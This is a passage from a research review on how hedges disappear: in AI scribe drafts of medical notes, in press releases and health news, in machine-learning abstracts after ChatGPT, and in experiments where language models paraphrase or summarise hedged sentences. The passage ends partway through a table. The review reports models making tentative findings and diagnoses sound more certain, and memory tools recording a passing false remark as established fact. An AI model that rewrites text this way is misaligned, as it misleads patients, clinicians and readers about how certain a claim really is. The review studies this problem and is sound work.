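A draft can also be faithful to the visit but too certain for the medical record. Zhou and colleagues note that doctors and patients talk in everyday language, which may use the standard hedges of medical writing less consistently. A doctor might tell a worried parent "it's just a virus" and write "likely viral infection" an hour later. In that case the doctor added the hedge when turning speech into prose, and the conversation contained no hedge for the AI scribe to drop.

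Fear of being sued is another reason for doctors to add a hedge. A specialist told Guo and colleagues that doctors learn to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection "in case it turns out differently". Hyland described the same self-protective hedging in academics. A doctor who is quite sure that a patient doesn't have lupus might still make that edit.

Billing rules may also affect how much doctors hedge. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) explains that in American outpatient care, staff who assign billing codes may not code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected", and must code the symptom instead. This discourages hedging, so it can't be why the clinicians in the outpatient study softened their drafts. But some of the clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed said that writing down the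 diagnoses they had considered helps to justify the bill, which gives them a reason to add terms like "possible" and "ruled out" whatever the draft was like. For hospital inpatients, by contrast, coders treat a "probable" diagnosis as established. Researchers could estimate how much billing matters by checking whether doctors add more hedges to drafts about inpatients than to drafts about outpatients.

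Doctors' edits could also understate how often drafts sound too sure, because doctors can only correct what they notice. Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that nobody would read the fiftieth note attentively after 49 perfect ones. His hospital has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

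*One note in three* (2026) avoids most of these problems by comparing notes from three scribes already in use with transcripts of what people said. In one case, a patient recalled a blood sugar test result of about 7.7%, and the note gave a definite 7.0%. In another, the clinician was arranging a heart tracing if a slot was free, and the note recorded it as done. A third note turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. These are clear cases of certainty inflation, and we can identify them without knowing why anyone edited the note. But the wrong blood sugar figure would have misled readers even with "about" in front of it. Another note left out the working diagnosis of gastroenteritis that the clinician had told the patient, so scribes can lose the claim as well as the doubt. Individual cases also can't show what share of spoken hedges goes missing. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) scores how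 often models keep diagnostic doubt, but it starts from written clinical text instead of speech.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration have already collected material that could be used to measure that share. They gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, had each produce notes, and compared the quality of the notes (University of Washington, 2026). Someone could mark every hedge in those recordings and count how many remain in each set of notes. Because the AI scribes and the clinicians worked from the same recordings, the count would also show whether AI scribes drop more hedges than people do.

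## Counts of hedges in science news, press releases and papers

Science news is easier to check than medical notes because the research paper, the press release and the news story are usually all public. Researchers can follow one finding through all three and see whether the wording becomes more certain. The results also show how much doubt people remove from a text without help from a language model.

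### Press releases and health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases about health research, which 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, they placed the main claim on a seven-level scale. The lowest two levels are for texts that make no claim or deny a relationship. In the researchers' example, the other five run from wine "is associated with" cancer, through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". A press release or story counted as exaggerated if its title or first two sentences made a claim higher on the scale than any in the article's abstract or discussion.

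*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, repeated the exercise with 582 news stories and 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

| | University press releases | Journal press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases with a stronger causal claim than the paper | 33% | 21% |
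| News stories with a stronger causal claim than the paper | 39% | 38% |
| The same, where the press release was already too strong | 81% | 80% |
| The same, where the press release was accurate | 18% | 26% |
| Press releases with more direct advice than the paper | 40% | 23% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release. Both studies are observational, so they can't rule out that journalists read the papers and overstated them independently, but other research suggests that journalists rely heavily on press releases. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, who normally approve the text before a university sends it out.

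These percentages count claims that became stronger, whether or not they lost a hedge. Changing "is associated with" to "might increase" moves a claim up two levels, so the story counts as exaggerated even though the journalist added a hedge. A story that changes "might increase" to "increases" also counts as exaggerated by two levels, but in that case the journalist removed a hedge. Because the percentages leave out claims that became weaker, they don't show whether press officers and journalists soften claims just as often.

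Caveats are uncertainty signals, so the figures for them bear more directly on the question. The researchers' example is a warning in a press release that a study "cannot say definitively that sugary drinks raise your blood pressure". When Sumner and colleagues pooled their two collections, only 14% of 428 press releases about correlational research had a caveat to the main claim. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were about nine times higher if the press release did. Journalists were no less likely to cover a study when its press release had a caveat, so press officers who cut caveats to attract coverage may be making their releases less accurate without getting more coverage.

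*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009), an earlier and smaller study, compared 23 press releases about cancer genetics with 71 news stories that followed. It coded how far each text presented genes as determining a person's health, and found no clear tendency for the news to be more deterministic. Here too, the press releases already left out qualifications and used simplifications such as "fat gene". The study didn't compare the press releases with the papers, so its result covers only the step from press release to news.

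The rate of exaggeration changes over time, as does the amount of editing in Hansard. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases overstated causation less often after the 2014 study appeared.

### Whether news sounds surer than the paper

Scholars have argued for decades about whether popular science removes hedges. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) review the dispute in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*. Jeanne Fahnestock compared a small set of parallel texts in 1986 and concluded that popular accounts drop hedges and so make findings sound more certain. Teppo Varttala found in 1999 that hedging was typical of popular medical articles too.

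In a pilot study by Choi and colleagues, two people labelled sentences about genetically modified crops from American newspapers and scientific abstracts. They marked 28% of 78 newspaper sentences as uncertain, compared with 20% of 75 sentences from abstracts, a difference small enough to be chance. The two sets of sentences didn't report the same findings. The labelling rules also counted vague sourcing, such as "some people claim", as uncertainty, so newspapers could score highly without being cautious.

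Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared matching findings on a much larger scale. Trained annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings on a six-point scale, and the researchers fitted a language model to predict the ratings. They applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in an American news story about the paper. On average the news version was less certain, even after they controlled for field, journal, sentence length and readability. They found no overall tendency for the news to overstate certainty, which they say contradicts earlier work.

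This may be partly because journalists round numbers. A reporter who writes "roughly a third" instead of 34.2% adds a hedge without doubting the result. But rounding can't fully explain the difference, because the news versions also expressed more uncertainty about whether an effect was likely to occur, which lowers the overall rating much more than a vague number does. Journalists did tend to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect", which made the news sound surer in that respect.

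Two choices in Pei and Jurgens's method could have affected the result. They matched findings by shared words, which favours stories that stay close to the abstract's wording. They also kept whole sentences from abstracts, but only the part of a news sentence that follows a verb like "find" or "conclude". The phrase "we conclude that" could therefore raise an abstract's certainty rating, while they removed the equivalent phrase from a news story before the model rated it.

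In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) took about 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, and paired each with a news report or a tweet about it. People with a degree in the subject rated the certainty of both versions on a four-point scale. The ratings differed in 60% of pairs. The news report or tweet was rated more certain than the paper in 33% of pairs, so it must have been rated less certain in about 27%. The share rated more certain was almost the same for news and tweets.

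The raters often disagreed with one another, however. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement this low, even two copies of the same sentence would often receive different ratings. Wührl and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to reliable raters, but some of the 60% is probably still noise. Noise should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so the six-point gap between rises and falls is a better guide to direction, and it is small. The lean disappears on a coarser scale, where reports made 15% of certain findings sound uncertain and 13% of uncertain findings sound certain.

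Wührl and colleagues also trained a classifier on these ratings and ran it on more than 100,000 further pairs. It rated the vast majority of tweets as surer than the papers, and news reports as surer to a lesser extent. This is hard to reconcile with the human ratings, in which only a third of tweets were surer. The human ratings are probably more reliable, because the classifier was only moderately accurate.

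One of their examples suggests how health news could be full of exaggeration without sounding more certain on average. A paper stated with confidence that certain conversations about weight were correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The news report said that talking to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. This turned a correlation into a cause, but the added "could" made the claim less certain. Sumner and colleagues would code the change as exaggeration, while a scale of certainty would rate the report lower than the paper. A language model trained on the report would still be trained on a hedge, but one attached to a claim that the researchers never made.

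### Abstracts and the papers they condense

Most of these studies use the abstract as at least part of their baseline, but an abstract is already a polished summary. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) found that press releases and news about medical trials tended to emphasise the benefits of the new treatment, and traced this to "spin" in the abstracts' conclusions. According to Sumner and colleagues, only four of 41 news stories contained spin where the abstract had none. If authors exaggerate their claims when they write the abstract, a comparison that starts from the abstract will miss the exaggeration.

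Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for this kind of inflation in eight journals from the publisher MDPI. Such inflation matters for language models because paywalls and copyright can leave them with only the abstract. Thelwall gave each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had it rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, in the discussion and in the conclusions. Each journal had between 193 and 2,955 articles with scores for all three sections.

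In six of the eight journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections scored about the same. In several journals, claims were stronger in the conclusions than in the abstract. A section's purpose may therefore matter more than its length, since authors raise objections to their result in the discussion and then sum up without them. A hand-coded study of Spanish business journals, which Thelwall cites, also found more hedges in discussions than in conclusions.

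No human checked the scores. Thelwall defends this by saying that the question was how a language model would read the claims, not how a person would. That is reasonable, but a single model scored all three sections in one reply, with access to the full article. Its scores may reflect a learned association between discussions and caution, or the general tone of the section, instead of the main claim. Scoring each section separately, with the headings removed, would be a fairer test.

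The result has modest implications for training data. Full papers include both the confident abstract and the cautious discussion, so training only on abstracts leaves out the caution. Researchers wrote these papers long before chatbots could help them, which shows that selecting text can remove caution even without AI rewriting.

### Machine-learning abstracts before and after ChatGPT

Many researchers began using chatbots to edit their papers soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 16,754 papers submitted before that date with 28,192 submitted later, all from four leading machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2025.

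The researchers counted ten hedging words in the abstracts: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". The rate of these words fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The researchers also counted seven assertive verbs, including "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove", whose rate barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

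Hedges were already rare before the 22.8% drop. The average abstract had 177 words in both periods, so 100 abstracts contained about 33 of these hedges before ChatGPT and 26 afterwards. At least two thirds of the earlier abstracts had none. The statistical test that Jang and colleagues used gives p < 10⁻⁶³, which rules out chance, but the value is so small mostly because the collection is large. The test result also implies that if you drew one abstract from each period at random, the earlier one would have the higher rate of hedging about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

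Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences that appear in both periods, so the addition of ICML and EMNLP in the later period doesn't explain the overall drop.

Jang and colleagues argue that the steady rate of assertive verbs is evidence that AI caused the decline in hedges, because assertive words should have become more common if researchers had become bolder. This isn't very convincing, since an author can make an abstract bolder by deleting "may" without adding an assertive word, as the biologist's editor did in the fish example. Several of the assertive verbs also describe performance more than certainty. "Outperforms", for example, can report a benchmark result regardless of how bold the author is.

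### How much of the drop AI could explain

Hedging was falling in at least one major journal well before chatbots. Thelwall reports that Yao and colleagues counted hedges in 2,652 articles that *Science* published between 1997 and 2021, and found that hedges became rarer. They linked the decline to a more promotional style of scientific writing. The decline shows that hedging can fall without AI, but *Science* is one journal, and not a machine-learning one, so the study doesn't show how fast hedging was falling at these conferences.

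In *SciZoom*, Jang and colleagues compare the averages of two blocks of years, and a steady decline from 2020 to 2025 could produce the same averages as a sudden fall in 2023. Going by the conference years, the papers in the two groups are about two and a half years apart on average, so a steady decline of 10% a year would account for the whole 23% drop. A trend that steep can't have lasted long, since it would have removed 92% of all hedges over the 24 years that Yao and colleagues studied. A more plausible decline of 2% a year would account for about 5 of the 23 percentage points. Yearly rates for 2020, 2021 and 2022 would help show whether hedging was already declining before 2023.

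The extent of AI editing gives another rough check. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts would otherwise have had the usual number of hedges, and AI removed every one, the overall rate would fall by 22.5%, just short of the observed drop of 22.8%. A chatbot is unlikely to delete every hedge, so either AI editing was more common at these conferences than in computer science as a whole, or something else contributed.

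More AI editing is quite likely, because machine-learning researchers were early users of these tools and the collection runs into 2025. If AI had edited half of the later abstracts, it would have had to remove about 46% of the hedges in those abstracts to cause the whole drop. Authors may also have picked up chatbots' style without using a chatbot on the abstract itself. AI editing probably explains some of the decline, and perhaps most of it, but these data can't separate its effect from a trend already under way.

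### What a count of words misses

A short list of hedge words can miss doubt expressed in other ways. The list in *SciZoom* leaves out "perhaps", "probably", "approximately" and "we believe". An editor who changes "may improve" to "has the potential to improve" lowers the count but keeps the doubt. Some phrases that became more common after ChatGPT also limit a claim. "Existing methods often" became about ten times as frequent, and "emerged as promising" more than four times. But these phrases are still rare. "Existing methods often" appears in only 174 of the 28,192 later abstracts, far too few to make up for the missing hedges.

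The list also counts words that express no doubt. In machine learning papers, for example, objects "appear" in images, and earlier methods "could" not handle long texts. A longer list would catch more hedges but also more false positives, like the "or" and "if" that Zhou and colleagues counted in medical notes.

Pei and Jurgens measured how well hedge counts match the certainty readers perceive. The correlation was 0.55, so the number of hedges accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ratings. Their example of strong doubt without a hedge from their list is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". In a random sample of findings, where most sentences contained no hedge, a simple statistical model that used only hedge words could not predict certainty at all. A model that used all the words did much better.

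Choi and colleagues built a hedge detector that looks at context and trained it on biology papers and Wikipedia. It worked well on those texts but was unreliable on abstracts and news about genetically modified crops. Their human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other. For example, only one of the two thought that "more than threefold" made a sentence uncertain.

Even a perfect count of hedges wouldn't show whether authors had become overconfident, because fewer hedges can be the right response to stronger evidence. An author might reasonably write that a method "may" generalise after testing it on two datasets, but drop the word after testing it on 30. The main text of the papers in *SciZoom* grew by 48% between the two periods, from about 9,400 words to 13,900. The extra text could include experiments that justify firmer claims, or caveats that authors used to put in the abstract.

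A change in subject matter could have a similar effect. Thelwall found hedges less common in a mathematics journal and an electronics journal than in the other six, possibly because writers don't need them for formal results. Pei and Jurgens found that larger teams write more certain abstracts, which could be because they run bigger experiments or include co-authors who know less about the details. Jang and colleagues did not adjust for topic or paper length and list both as future work. The most useful evidence would be the drafts that authors gave to a chatbot, since the finished abstracts can't show whether a hedge was removed or never written.

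## Experiments in which models paraphrase hedged sentences

Researchers can test whether a model removes hedges by choosing the text it rewrites and comparing the two versions. In *From "May" to "Is"*, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave language models scientific and medical sentences to rewrite and checked whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than its source.

The 397 scientific findings came from SPICED, a dataset that matches sentences from papers with news reports and tweets. Models either paraphrased each finding in one sentence or rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. The 800 medical sentences came from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. The researchers chose half for sounding certain and half for sounding uncertain. Models either paraphrased these sentences or put them into simpler language. Five models did all four tasks: OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, Anthropic's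 Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The main measure is the share of rewrites whose expressed certainty differs from the source, which Belem and colleagues call certainty distortion (CD):

$$\text{CD} = \frac{n_{\uparrow} + n_{\downarrow}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rewrites, $n_{\uparrow}$ the number that sound surer than the source and $n_{\downarrow}$ the number that sound less sure. In an invented example, a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 30 surer and 20 less sure. Its CD is 50%, and it raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it. A model that made 25 surer and 25 less sure would also have a CD of 50%, so the measure shows a lean towards certainty only when split into rises and falls.

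### How well the judge works

Belem and colleagues had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare each source with its rewrite and pick one of five verdicts, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They compared pairs because a model scoring each sentence separately often gave the same score to two sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly". Counting hedges would also have missed changes such as one rewrite's change from "we show" to "our analysis proves". The model compared every pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts differed only in strength, the researchers used the weaker one. The verdicts conflicted for 7% to 18% of the scientific rewrites, depending on the model and task, and a stronger model then reviewed those pairs.

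The researchers tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences that other models had deliberately rewritten to be more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each kind. It identified 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. Of the pairs meant to be equally certain, it called 62 ties, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 and reported a change in the other 13 (nine rises and four falls). Some of those 13 changes may have been real, since the researchers themselves often disagreed about such pairs. Still, a CD of 12% or 13% could be mostly false alarms. The difference between nine rises and four falls is too small to show that the judge is biased towards finding increases, but it would be worth testing with more pairs.

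As a check on the judge, 129 American adults with university degrees each compared 20 scientific findings with machine rewrites. They often disagreed about which version sounded surer, with agreement beyond chance (Krippendorff's alpha) of only about 0.25. The judge agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, and it matched their average verdict better than a typical annotator did. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, although many readers won't notice a change that the average reader perceives. Agreement in the general public is probably even lower, because participants first had to match the majority on at least four of five practice pairs.

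The annotators saw no radiology text, so the medical results have less support. One X-ray report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". A model paraphrased this as saying it was "difficult to determine whether or not" there was any. The judge gave the paraphrase the highest possible score for increased certainty, which looks like a mistake.

The judge could also have missed real changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change of commitment in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly" with "exactly", and asked four models whether the new version kept the meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 altered passages when the rest of the passage was unchanged, and 60 of 77 when another model had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals for all four models, by 23 to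 60 percentage points. Belem and colleagues asked their judge specifically about certainty, which should help. But the 91% and 99% success rates come from lightly edited sentences, and the judge may do worse on sentences that a model has heavily reworded.

### Changes by task and model

Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of scientific paraphrases changed certainty, as did 44% to 75% of news-style rewrites and 12.5% to 38% of medical rewrites.

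Most of the changes were slight. If only verdicts of "clearly" more or less certain count, the range for news-style rewrites drops to 4–16%. In one slight change, the claim that a social media presence "may be more important" to a model's career than an agency contract became "can matter more". In a larger one, Gemini changed a claim that the happiness following a birth "may be strongest" to "is strongest". Four of the five models still clearly raised certainty more often than they clearly lowered it, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

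With slight changes included, most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it:

| Model | Rises per fall, scientific | Rises per fall, medical |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The exceptions are gpt-5.4-nano, which was roughly balanced on scientific text, and Llama, which was balanced on scientific text and deflated more than it inflated on medical text. But Llama's result depends on the judge. Belem and colleagues also scored the rewrites with a small classifier they had trained on human ratings collected by Wührl and colleagues. The classifier detected fewer changes overall, but by its scores Llama inflated 22% of scientific paraphrases and deflated 12%, and for medical paraphrases the figures were 12% and 1%. By the same scores,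 gpt-5.4-nano was still roughly balanced on scientific text, deflating slightly more often than it inflated in paraphrases and slightly less often in news-style rewrites.

These averages include many sentences that had no hedge to lose. Belem and colleagues counted 1.54 hedging words per 100 words in the scientific findings, or a little under one for every two sentences. The quarter of findings that sounded least certain is therefore more informative about what happens to hedges. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of these sound more certain. The models also made 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter sound less certain. Some of this is unavoidable, because sentences at either extreme can hardly become more extreme. But the two groups were the same size, so this limit alone can't explain why increases in certainty outnumbered decreases. Together, these changes reduce the contrast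 between tentative and confident findings and raise the average certainty.

Medical sentences changed less often than scientific ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that models fall back on familiar wording for general scientific claims because their training data included such claims, whereas it included nothing about a particular patient's lungs. The prompts may also have contributed, because only the one for scientific paraphrases told models to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that has to avoid repeating "may" needs a substitute, which could express more certainty.

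*Possible or Definite?*, the closest thing to an independent replication, found larger losses in medical text. It covers 1,200 hospital documents with 9,184 marked expressions such as "possible pneumonia", each graded on a five-level uncertainty scale. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised documents for another clinician or rewrote them for the patient. Without special instructions, they kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and turned about two in five marked expressions into definite statements.

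Part of the difference probably arises because summaries have to leave things out. Errors in the benchmark may also contribute, because two reviewers who checked a sample found that the software had marked only 82% of the expressions correctly. The benchmark supports the finding that models often strengthen tentative diagnoses, but it can't show whether they also soften firm ones, because none of its five levels covers a condition that the doctor states is present.

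### Larger models

Small models are cheap to run but may be careless, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from the same three companies. They report the share of rewrites that changed and the share that became surer, and the difference is the share that became less sure:

| Model | News: surer | News: less sure | Medical paraphrase: surer | Medical paraphrase: less sure |
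|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

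Every model changed the certainty of at least 39.5% of sentences when paraphrasing news and at least 11% when paraphrasing medical text. The direction of these changes varied much more than their frequency. On news, gpt-5.4 made twice as many findings less certain as more certain, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite. Larger Claude models raised the certainty of news findings less often, but Opus raised the certainty of medical sentences more often than Sonnet did. Increased certainty is common, but these results don't support treating it as a fixed property of machine rewriting. How a corpus changes would depend on which model rewrote it and what kind of text it contained.

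Because gpt-5.4-mini was the judge, its judgments could have been biased towards its own rewrites and those of related models. The results from the classifier trained on human ratings make this less likely. They also show that gpt-5.4-mini changed fewer news findings than gpt-5.4-nano, and that more of its changes were falls than rises.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Text on the web can be rewritten several times before it reaches a training corpus. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and they compared every version with the original sentence. In scientific text, most of the change happened on the first pass. In medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one pass and 40% after five. The share made less certain stayed roughly flat for every model, and below 15% for all but Llama.

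Later passes inflated a smaller share of the remaining sentences than the first did. If each pass had inflated a fifth of them, the total would have reached about 67%. The researchers give an example in which "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first step might seem harmless by itself. Medical text also offers more opportunities for gradual strengthening, with 4.84 hedging words per 100, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. That fits the different results for the two kinds of text, although they differ in many other ways.

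Longer chains can also make confident text less confident. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten short passages about artificial sweeteners that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". They passed each through 100 relays of Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated every chain 100 times. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the passages started between 2.4 and 7.2 and finished within 0.6 points of one another, at around 4.4. Hedged passages gained up to 1.78 points, and assertive ones lost up to 2.60.

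The task was looser than paraphrase, because each relay had to "share the important parts" with the next. The passages at both ends of the range were also artificial. Few scientists would describe a result about sweeteners as a mathematical fact. If most real text is nearer the hedged end, the same pull towards the middle would make most of it sound more certain. The loss of contrast doesn't depend on where the text starts. After 100 relays, the originally assertive passages averaged 4.54 and the originally hedged ones 4.29, so a reader could hardly have told them apart.

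Rewriting can also remove the source of a claim. Software that gives AI agents a memory condenses conversations into notes. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two such systems, mem0 and LangMem, with five messages falsely reporting that someone called Alice had become an administrator. One was a casual "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". Both systems turned all five into a confident, dated record that Alice was an administrator. The messages contained no hedges to remove, but an agent that consulted the record later would not know that the claim rested on a passing remark.

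### Whole abstracts and human journalists

Models may treat a sentence differently when they can see the text around it. Belem and colleagues had the five smaller models paraphrase or summarise 500 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots could have helped write them. The models also paraphrased or simplified the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge first matched each claim with its counterpart in the new version, then compared their certainty.

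Between 15% and 25% of the claims in the abstracts changed, far fewer than for single scientific sentences. But the changes were more lopsided, with rises 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as falls. In the X-ray reports, 2% to 5% of sentences changed, and the ratio of rises to falls ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations, which helps explain the low rate. The paraphrase prompt for whole reports told models to avoid copying phrases, so that instruction can't be the main reason scientific text changed more.

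These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences. The researchers had no human ratings to validate the judge on whole documents, and the judge's accuracy depends on matching the right claims. The abstract figures also combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, so they don't show how lopsided the results would be for paraphrases alone.

Human journalists also change certainty. SPICED includes a published news sentence for each finding, and the same judge rated 23.9% of these as different from the paper in certainty, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news-style rewrites. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists may have had more context and different aims. The selection of sentences probably also favours the journalists, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated a close match in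 content, and didn't filter the models' output in this way.

The estimate for humans also depends heavily on the method. It is 60% for news and tweets together when based on the noisy human ratings in Wührl and colleagues' study. A fair test would give journalists and models the same findings and instructions, then have readers compare the texts without knowing who wrote them.

### Why rewrites become surer

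One possible cause is compression, since an editor can delete hedges to save words without changing the main claim. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But news-style rewrites remained more prone to overstate certainty after the researchers adjusted for length and similarity of meaning. Even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, about 45% to 55% of the news-style ones sounded more certain for several models. Models must therefore be replacing cautious wording with stronger wording as well as cutting it. In one example, about a theory of how cells open and close channels, Gemini changed "is also consistent with" to "reinforces".

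Random word choice is not the cause either. Models normally pick each token partly by chance. When the researchers made them always choose the most probable token, certainty changed 9% to 20% more often, and most of the extra changes were rises. These models therefore seem to assign the highest probability to strong wording, and some randomness occasionally leads to a more cautious phrase.

A model might also strengthen claims it believes and weaken those it doubts. This would matter for honesty, because the rewrite would mix the author's confidence with the model's own. To test this possibility, Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, which is too weak to explain much and the opposite of the expected direction. But a model's stated opinion may not reflect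 the probabilities it computes, so the test doesn't rule out an influence from internal confidence.

Models may also have learned each genre's habits from their training text. Science journalism often favours strong claims, while radiology has standard phrases for degrees of doubt, which would fit the higher rates of hedge loss in news-style rewrites and the lower rates in medical ones. If so, earlier polishing by humans could be teaching models to polish in the same way. These experiments did not test that, and another possible cause is training on human preferences, which may reward decisive answers.

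### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested the most obvious remedy by adding three instructions to the scientific prompts, one after another. These told the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of paraphrases that changed in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share for news-style rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

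The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty about equally, so rises were still more common. The third brought the two roughly into balance. The share of paraphrases that became more certain fell from 26.7% with none of the instructions to 19.4% with all three. That is a real improvement for someone who wants to rewrite a corpus without raising its average certainty. But around 40% of sentences still changed in certainty, and a sentence that has become too tentative doesn't correct another that has become too sure. Some of that 40% is presumably the judge's error, since it often found differences between sentences meant to be equally certain.

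*Possible or Definite?* also tested a prompt that told models to keep hedged statements hedged, which only partly prevented distortion. In Kaliutau's experiment, the model that reworded the passages was told to keep all qualifications, but a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible unplanned shift in 20.

Larger models from 2026 also only partly follow instructions about style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, some of them transcripts of oral history. All three made the stories more polished, with longer words, more varied vocabulary and fewer uses of "I" and "we". Contractions such as "can't" fell most sharply in the oral-history transcripts. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall effect by 32%. The request limited additions, such as emotional words, more than it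 limited cuts to the first person.

If hedges behave like first-person pronouns, they will be hard to protect with a prompt. But van Nuenen did not measure hedges, and one of the examples suggests otherwise. A writer described a break-up that ended "on what I think is good terms", and GPT-5.4 kept the "I think" when it tidied the rest of the sentence. Counting hedges in the oral-history stories before and after rewriting would test fairly directly what happens when a model polishes transcribed speech. Scientific findings and X-ray reports can't show this.

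Checking the rewrite afterwards may work better than asking for a careful one. Kaliutau gave the four judges a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and similar commitments, and wrong approvals of the reworded passages fell by 24 to 76 percentage points. With the checklist, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, but Gemma 4 31B approved 19 of 80. Without it, the judges often detected the change but treated it as unimportant. For example, DeepSeek approved a passage in which "often" had become "always" and described the shift as minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that shift.

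A developer could use such a check to discard rewrites that alter a claim's strength and keep the original text instead. The drawback would depend on how many good rewrites the check also rejects, which Kaliutau didn't measure with full paraphrases. Such rejections could be a problem, since GLM 5.3 Flash, when using the checklist, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed.

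## Experiments on machine summaries and edits

A summary can claim more than its source without dropping a hedge. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 older men, a summary saying that the drug lowers blood pressure extends the finding to everyone who might take it. Tests of machine summaries have mostly measured this kind of overgeneralization, whereas the paraphrasing experiments measured certainty.

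### How summaries widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 condensed abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 condensed full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conclusion can widen, shown here with their own examples:

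| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
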